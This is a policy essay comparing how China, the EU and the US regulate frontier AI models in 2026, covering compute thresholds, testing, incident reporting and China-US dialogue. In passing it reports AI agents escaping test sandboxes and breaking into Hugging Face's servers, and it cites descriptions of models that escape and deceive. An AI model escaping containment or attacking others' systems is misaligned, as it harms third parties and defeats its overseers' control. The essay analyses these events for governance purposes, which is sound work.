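Releasing the weights of a model well below the frontier has real benefits and adds little danger, because attackers already have tools that are just as good. Before releasing the weights of a model near the frontier, a developer should find out what an attacker could do with a modified copy and give outside auditors access to the model. Z.AI's framework recommends both steps, but no Chinese rule requires either.

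## How the Chinese arrangement compares with others

The European Union requires some of what Z.AI's framework only recommends. Developers that offer the largest models there must test them for severe risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. California requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans. Britain has a state institute that tests models, but no law requires developers to submit them. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it used export law to take two models offline.

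### What triggers a duty

Filing requirements in China depend on whether the public can use a service, while the EU and California rules depend on how much computing was used to train the model.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may extend the heavier duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026,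 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows it closely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

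Engineers estimate the computing used in training with a simple formula, in which tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads:

Operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the European threshold and far below the American one of 10^26. Many Chinese open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in this calculation, so a model with a very large total number of parameters can still fall below the American threshold.

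A developer can tell before training starts whether a model will cross a computing threshold. But the amount of computing used is a better measure of a model's cost than of its danger. Developers learn to get more from each operation, so a threshold that once covered only the most capable models will later miss some that are equally capable.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. This is a more direct test of risk than a count of operations or the size of the audience. TC260 proposed something similar in 2024, when it suggested registering systems above an unspecified capacity.

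Secrecy removes much of the benefit, because a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model qualifies. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that export controls on encryption long used published key lengths as thresholds, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing a rough screening criterion and keeping the detailed tests secret.

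### Who tests, and who chooses the tester

In China a provider may do its own assessment before filing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that developers must have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement goes a little further than the Act, which allows internal testing.

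The stricter rule comes from the code of practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories promise to use independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and the list that the Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

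The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the models, made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers three weeks earlier. The office asked how the largest companies use outside experts and monitor models after release.

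In the United States, the federal tester is mainly an intelligence agency. The June order invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, but rules out any compulsory licence. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would like access to every model and declined to name the companies taking part. The agency knows a great deal about computer attacks, but outsiders will rarely be able to check its conclusions, and other governments will have little reason to trust them.

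The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added private auditors. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models in training and in use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

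National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord does not specify what an auditor must test or who may conduct the audit. Each company can choose its own auditor, who will want to be rehired the next year. State law may help. Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted a process for validating AI auditors this autumn and that Illinois requires safety audits.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a better position because it belongs to the government's science and technology department, sells no models and receives no fee from the companies it examines. It also names the model when it publishes some unwelcome results, which CAICT often avoids doing. But the institute cannot demand access to an unreleased closed model, so it depends on staying on good terms with the developers it assesses. Open weights remove this problem, so the institute could have tested Kimi K3 whether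 or not Moonshot wanted it to.

Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks was behind the American one, and that the science of measuring these risks was immature everywhere. Shanghai AI Laboratory's later work narrows the gap, but Chinese institutes have published nothing comparable to the joint British and American tests of a 32-step attack.

### What the public can find out

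The Chinese government publishes the names of services that have completed filing, but not their assessment reports. In the EU, developers publish a summary of training content, while the detailed safety reports under the code go to the AI Office and stay mostly confidential. California requires more public disclosure, as its largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators in it.

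The federal review is less open than any of these. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose a review or its result. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because chief executive Sam Altman mentioned it. Americans can read a company's safety framework on its website but may never learn whether the NSA thought the model dangerous.

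Companies' reports to regulators can miss incidents. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had received incident reports under the AI Act but had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. China's four-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents starts at discovery, so it also does not help when a company is unaware of an incident. A European official has at least described the problem publicly, which gives researchers and legislators information they can use.

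### Who can stop a model, and what it costs to disobey

The US government has the fewest formal rules but made the most forceful intervention of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the company responded by disabling both models for all its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

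No Chinese regulator is known to have halted a leading model because of its dangerous abilities. The American order shows that a government can do so within hours when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but it is a poor precedent in other respects. De Mooy criticises the lack of published criteria, fixed timelines and a clear legal basis, and suggests that laboratories complied because resisting would have left them worse off. Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". Officials could use such a power to protect the public from a dangerous model or to favour one company over another, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

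The Commission has a clearer legal basis but has used it less. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) sets out the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. California can impose at most $1 million per violation, and the accord carries no penalty. The top fine under China's amended Cybersecurity Law, 10 million yuan, is close to California's, although Chinese regulators can also suspend a service.

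Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the summer's sandbox escapes as the first real test of these powers. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg and relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesman confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

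The case will probably depend on where research ends, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission loses that argument, European law will have much the same gap as Chinese law at the stage where several of the year's worst incidents began. The Commission may also hold back for political reasons, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

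American law could soon change. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let stricter state laws stand, widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a group of business leaders wants the government to have authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. The administration, by contrast, has tried in the past year to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these is a statute, so California's law remains in force.

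### Voluntary frameworks

The closest American counterpart to TC260's framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. CAICT's four-step sequence follows nearly the same order, and both let the company decide how much risk to accept.

Sheehan and Singer make a similar comparison between NIST's document and the second edition of the Chinese framework. They expected China to turn its advice into binding standards much faster, and they have been partly right so far. China is developing a mandatory standard for agents, while following NIST's framework remains voluntary for most American companies. But making advice binding quickly does little good if the drafters leave out the risks that are hardest to test, as they did with deception and biological weapons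 in the standard for generative AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than NIST by naming capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines are the same idea, but a model in the laboratory's red zone should not go forward at all, while OpenAI may proceed if it judges its safeguards sufficient.

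The difference mattered in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level for cyberattack, the first of its models to be rated that high, and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Whether the release was prudent depends on how well those restrictions hold, and OpenAI, which profits from the release, made the decision.

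Companies can also rewrite such rules. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to revise its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor, dropped a pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. In the new policy, Anthropic promises regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety, which outsiders can criticise but not enforce.

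These frameworks remain more useful than the commitments that Chinese companies signed in 2024, because readers can compare what a developer did with what it said it would do. China's advantage is that its companies face a regulator before they open a public service. Neither arrangement gives anyone outside a company a firm right to stop it from training a more dangerous model.

### Control over content

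Europe and the United States also regulate AI output. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That percentage is more than twice the maximum for a developer that fails to assess whether its model could help to attack a power grid. Harm to an identifiable victim is easier to prove than a risk that has not materialised, and European legislators, like Chinese ones, have responded to that difference.

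The important difference is that the Chinese tests have a political part. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a chatbot to defend a government's view of its own history. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules and expect it to stay that way.

Politics has also had some influence on American guidance. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. This influence is much weaker than in China because companies can ignore NIST, but it shows that political content can enter or leave a safety document without any new evidence about risk.

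Content control also affects how far foreigners can rely on Chinese results. A certificate that a service has met the national standard covers both political obedience and protection against fraud or discrimination, so a regulator in Brazil or Kenya would have to separate the two before using it. The tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory are easier to use abroad because they measure what a model can do.

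### One model under three arrangements

Suppose a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue has trained the model from the earlier calculation, using about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The model can work as an agent, and in the laboratory it breaks into a simulated company network without help. The company plans to publish the weights and run a public agent service in China, the EU and the United States.

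The last column of the table shows how the American result would change if training had used ten times as much computing power. The table leaves out voluntary steps and includes only rules specific to AI, except for the Chinese reporting deadline, which comes from general cybersecurity measures.

| Event | China | European Union | United States | United States, ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
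| The model breaks into the simulated network | Nothing | Report: the Commission must know that the model exceeds the threshold | Nothing | Report: regular summary to California of risks from internal use |
| The company publishes the weights | Probably nothing | Test and report | Nothing | Report: published safety report |
| The company opens the agent service | Test, report, and delay until filing is complete | Test and report; labels on output | Nothing | Report: published safety report |
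| An agent escapes from a test and enters another company's server | Report within four hours if the damage is relatively major | Report, within five days under the code; the research exclusion may apply | Nothing | Report to California within 15 days, but only if the incident counts as critical |
| Officials conclude that the released model is too dangerous | Delay: suspension of the service | Delay: restriction, withdrawal or recall | Delay only through other laws, such as export controls | The same |

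Of the three, only China would delay the agent service's launch. The delay would do little to reduce the danger in this case, because the required tests would not measure the model's ability to break into networks.

In China, publishing a model's weights probably does not count as a public service under the filing rules. A developer could therefore release the weights in March, for example, and complete filing for its own agent in June. By then, people abroad could have run the model for three months, with its safeguards removed if they wished. As drafted, the export controls proposed in October would not prevent this.

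The EU would require the most relevant test, because developers must look for systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. Its rules also apply to a Chinese company that makes the weights available to Europeans through a download site, and that company would have to appoint a representative in the EU. A developer in Hangzhou could therefore have more duties under EU law than under Chinese law before releasing the same model, though the EU might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe.

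In Europe, however, the developer could normally publish the weights once it had submitted its report, without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office read the report a month later and ordered a recall, copies already downloaded would remain in circulation, so for open weights a power to act after release is much less useful than a test before it.

The American arrangement places almost no requirements on the smaller version of the model, despite what it can do. The company could choose whether to offer it to the NSA, which would have up to 30 days to examine it and might class it as a covered frontier model. If the model used ten times the computing, the developer would have to publish its safety framework and a report, and the Illinois law might also require an audit, but the developer could still release the weights on the day it published the report. The agent's escape might not count as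 a critical incident in California, where the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has begun to materialise.

A sensible approach would combine China's timing with Europe's choice of what to test. The developer of a model like this one would have an outside team test its cyber abilities, and would wait for the results before publishing the weights. The American experience suggests that the criteria should be public, because otherwise every delay will look like a favour to a competitor.

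### The dispute over pace

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate on the same aim. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including some of their own staff, had already asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to CBS News.

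The NSA's review begins shortly before release, and Chinese filing begins when a company wants to open a service. An evaluator embedded in the company would see things that a visitor cannot, because they could look at a model during training, read the logs of failed tests and learn of a sandbox escape the next morning. The risk, familiar from banks and nuclear plants, is that inspectors who spend years beside the people they inspect come to share those people's view of what is normal.

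China's state press rejected the proposals within days. According to CNA, China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and complained that the three companies were writing the rules of a club before announcing who could join. Global Times called them a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would make loss of control more likely, because more mistakes would happen before everyone learned from them. Neither editorial engaged much with the incidents that had prompted the essay.

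The Chinese critics are right that a collective slowdown benefits the leaders of a race. If all developers advance at half speed, the company in front stays there for twice as long. The American government has also given Beijing reasons for suspicion. The June order lists "global AI dominance" among its aims, and Lau and colleagues describe a bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. There is suspicion in the United States too, where plaintiffs have already sued the companies under antitrust law over their alleged coordination.

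But American companies and the American government wanted different things in September, although the editorials treat them as partners in one plan. The White House has continued to promote rapid development to stay ahead of China, regardless of what the laboratories advised. Amodei's first step would also be an odd way to hold China back, because it restricts nobody there. Outside evaluators at Anthropic would slow the company and reduce its secrecy, but they would have no effect on DeepSeek's freedom to operate.

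The American side is right that checks starting at release are weak, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. TC260's description of models that escape and deceive fits his account. China has nevertheless proposed nothing that would have an independent observer present before release.

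The proposal to slow down is much vaguer than the one for evaluators. Nobody has specified how fast developers should go, how an outsider would measure their speed, or what discovery would allow them to speed up again. Anthropic's record also gives reason for doubt, because the company gave up its promise to pause alone and now asks for a slowdown that others would share. That position is consistent with believing that pausing alone only hands the lead to someone less careful, but also with caring mainly about the lead.

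If the closed developers paused for six months while the developers of open models, many of them Chinese, kept their speed, the gap of four to seven months that the British institute estimated would shrink to a month at most and might close. The followers would probably slow down as well, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the output of the leaders' models. The effect of a one-sided pause depends mainly on how much they would slow down, and there is no good measurement of that.

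Several other facts would help settle the dispute. Supporters of a slower pace need to show that safety researchers would use the extra months well, for instance by naming a known problem they could solve in half a year. The companies should publish what their embedded evaluators found and whether a release changed as a result. Nobody outside China's laboratories knows whether Chinese agents have escaped from internal tests, as American ones have. The American record looks worse partly because American companies disclosed their failures.

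## China's proposals for international cooperation

China has said since 2023 that the United Nations should lead on AI, and its foreign ministry repeated this when American executives called for slower AI development. China has set out its position in an initiative, an action plan and a plan for a new world organisation, none of which places a binding duty on developers. The most practical step so far came in September 2026, when China and the United States agreed in bilateral talks to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

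### The Initiative, the Action Plan and the proposed organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The initiative is a short list of principles that created no new obligations for governments that endorsed it. China called for AI to stay under human control and for governments to test and manage systems according to their risk. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, an evident reference to American chip controls, and supported UN talks on an international body to govern the technology.

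The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 points and is more practical, but most of them concern access: data centres, open-source models, energy, and training for developing countries. The point on safety calls for countries to develop a shared system of risk tests, exchange information about threats, and prepare for emergencies. It sets no format or deadline for sharing that information and names no recipient. If Brazil's cybersecurity agency found criminals using a Chinese open-weight model against Brazilian banks, the plan would give it grounds to expect help from Beijing but would not tell it whom to contact.

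Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, found that security had lost ground in national AI policies since 2025, while promoting development had become their central theme. Chinese cooperation on AI development already exists in Malaysia, where a company called Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips with DeepSeek's models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from Z.AI. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

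A country that adopts an open-weight model also takes on its weak safeguards, so this cooperation can spread the risks that the safety proposals are meant to reduce. Yao includes safety evaluation tools among the things richer countries should help poorer ones build. These tools deserve more prominence than Chinese announcements usually give them.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, Yao still described it as a Chinese proposal for a platform mainly for the countries of the Global South. It is unclear which countries would belong to it or what it could require of them. It would need only money and willing members to train officials and lend out computing power, but its members would have to sign a treaty before it could inspect laboratories in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

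The proposed organisation is also somewhat at odds with China's support for the UN. China and the other BRICS members have adopted a declaration that rejects duplication in global AI governance and puts the UN at the centre. A body in Shanghai could avoid duplication if it provided only training and equipment and left rules to the UN, but its charter would have to make that division clear.

### An international standard

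On 24 November 2026 the market regulator, SAMR, told a press conference that China and several other countries had jointly drafted an international guide to responding to the risks of generative AI systems. The guide addresses dangers that many countries share, such as deepfakes and poisoned models. Xinhua's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) calls the guide both an international standard and a proposal for one in the same sentence, and "proposal" is the safer description.

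The guide's title follows the pattern used by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. If the guide is going through them, national delegations will comment and vote on it at several stages, which often takes about three years. Xinhua also calls it the world's first proposed international standard on governing generative AI, though in 2023 ISO and IEC published guidance on managing AI risks in general.

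Even a voluntary standard could be useful. A hospital in Jakarta could write it into a contract with a Chinese or American supplier, and a developer could prepare one set of risk documents for several markets. Foreign delegates would probably object to any clause on "socialist core values", so the negotiation might separate the technical and political parts of *anquan* better than any domestic committee has. The guide will help less with frontier models if its drafters cover only deepfakes and poisoned data.

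### What the scientists agreed

In April 2026 two groups that included Chinese scientists published appeals within a week of each other. The first came from 16 Chinese associations, among them the China Computer Federation. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the associations wanted safety to be a bottom-line requirement for AI research, and that they named loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as possible systemic risks. Three months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

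The associations' remedies are much less specific than their list of dangers. They asked for academic exchanges, equal participation by all countries and an AI governance body under the UN. They also defended each country's right to make policies suited to its own conditions. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* reports that Liang Zheng, one of the experts involved, said governance was failing to keep pace with the technology. The published summaries contain no measures that would speed governance up. The China Association for Science and Technology, which announced the initiative, works under Party leadership, and the text stays close to official positions.

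The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced a stricter statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in English and Chinese. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley founded this series of meetings, which began in 2023. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April.

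The participants predicted that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had before. They asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyber capability. A model that crossed a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay wider access. They wanted a "legal compact" to enforce this rule because they believed voluntary commitments alone would not be enough, and they considered delay especially important for models with open weights.

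On biology, they proposed limiting the most dangerous AI capabilities and datasets to vetted users until better defences exist. Developers of open-weight models would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders, which would add a check outside the model before any DNA is made.

Some later evidence fits the cyber forecast. The FBI has warned that hackers have used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, against American companies and government agencies since August. Early findings suggest that hackers also used it to break into the College Board, which runs a university entrance exam in the United States, Xinhua reports. These cases support the direction of the forecast more than its full extent, because stealing applicants' personal data is much less serious than shutting down a power grid.

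In the London statement, prominent scientists from China and the United States agreed on when a model's release should be delayed. Neither government has accepted this as a general rule. The signatories did not quantify the threshold, and they cannot make commitments for either government.

### The channel between Beijing and Washington

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the official dialogue, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from a Tsinghua security centre.

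The renewed talks began as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. Both men have the authority to strike a deal, but neither runs an agency that would detect an AI system acting outside human control.

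Trump and Xi met in Washington the same week. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the meeting produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

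Foreign minister Wang Yi said on 23 October that China and the United States had both the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well. He wanted them to guard against risks and discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China normally wants global rules to be discussed at the UN, but here it was prepared to discuss them with one rival first.

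Bessent gave the clearest account of the agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

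Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a firmer result, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

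Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This Chinese account is more general than Bessent's and is compatible with it, but does not confirm it.

UDN reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the session as planned for that month. No account of it appears to have been published by early December, so it is uncertain whether it took place. The Shenzhen summit covered some of the same topics, but the two presidents probably did not compare test methods.

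### What needs little trust

Cooperation needs little trust when a false statement is easy to detect and an honest one gives away little.

| Form of cooperation | What each side hands over | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions | Almost nothing |
| Incident notices | Time, target and containment steps | Embarrassment, some intelligence |
| Test methods | Procedures and scoring rules | Hints for attackers, if too detailed |
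| Model access | An unreleased model, perhaps without safeguards | Theft of the model |
| Dangerous test data | Questions about weapons or unpatched flaws | The knowledge itself |
| Verification of limits | Records of chips and training runs | Commercial and military secrets |

Agreeing on vocabulary is the easiest first step toward cooperation, and a needed one. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi agreed to the term. Chinese sources, however, still call the talks an AI dialogue. A promise to limit superintelligence could therefore apply to every chatbot or only to systems that do not yet exist.

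In the English text of the London scientists' statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference seems unintentional, but in a treaty, a discrepancy of that size could cause years of legal disputes. Much of the preparatory work on AI terminology already exists. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues since 2019, and each has published three studies of AI terms.

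Incident notices come next. Xiao, the centre's deputy director, worries that governments will increasingly take a malfunction for a hostile act. Suppose an agent run by a Chinese company starts attacking a hospital network in Ohio. American officials might reasonably assume that the Chinese state had ordered it. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the same collection, proposes a minimum notice for military AI incidents that would suit this case too:

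- when the incident happened
- which sectors it affected
- how confident the sender is about who caused it
- any signs of disguise
- what the sender has done to contain it

Qi would use the channel only to establish what is happening and leave blame for later. The American side could check the notice against the hospital's own network logs instead of relying on Beijing's word. A government could still use the channel to deny responsibility for an attack it had ordered, but each false notice the other side exposed would make the next one less believable.

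Dong Ting, another contributor, cites the direct link between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, one important letter from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to receive and decode. The two countries set up the link in 1963 and first used it in a crisis in 1967. It settled none of their disputes, but it gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react. Kelly and colleagues argue that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis, which is a good reason to send routine test messages now.

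A government can share information about an incident only if it has that information. China requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within hours, while the United States has no comparable federal rule for AI developers. OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and better communication between governments would not have shortened that time.

Governments can also exchange test methods without exchanging models. Two institutes could agree on common test conditions and then each test its own country's models. American testers can already download China's open-weight models, but Chinese institutes cannot download the leading American ones. China might therefore gain more from honest American reports than the United States would from Chinese ones, which would give Washington bargaining power.

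*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argue for the talks as a source of insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that argument would have a reason to say less. This concern is easier to manage when the two sides agree in advance on what each will share than in open conversation.

Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the China-US AI dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would need somewhat more trust, but each government could write and publish its own rule, and the other could at least check that the rule existed. It would also cover the stage where both countries' current rules are weakest.

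### What needs much trust

Giving foreign testers access to an unreleased model is far harder. The most informative tests use a version without safeguards. Anyone who stole the parameters would have the whole product, and even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on a single portable drive. Britain and the United States can test together because they have shared secrets for decades, a history that China and the United States lack.

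Dangerous test data raises a similar problem. A good set of questions about pathogens partly explains how to misuse them, and attackers could exploit any unpatched software flaw included in a cyber test. The London proposal to restrict such material to vetted users works within one country, but neither government is likely to accept the other's vetting. Each could keep its own questions private and share only the scores, but the other would have to trust that the scores were accurate.

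Verifying a limit on training is harder still. Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency, would reach the limit in:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

An inspector who visited every three months could miss an entire training run. Continuous monitoring would catch it, but only at sites the inspectors knew about, and a developer could split the work or rent chips in a third country. Inspectors would need a reliable count of each country's chips.

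American export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to hide what computing hardware they have. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that opened its inventory to verify a safety limit might reveal hardware it was not supposed to have. Washington would struggle to get an inventory for both safety verification and export enforcement, so it would have to choose between them.

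This problem is acute in the military understanding reached in Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. An officer who approved a machine's plan after two seconds might satisfy the wording. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao suggests deepening existing principles in military matters and looking for practical cooperation in less sensitive fields. These are the right priorities as long as nobody treats the principles as safeguards.

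### The United Nations as main channel

Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory, but an AI-assisted attack could still shut down their hospitals. This is the best argument for governing AI through the UN. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said countries differ hugely in their ability to deal with AI risks, and called for a multilateral framework backed by independent oversight.

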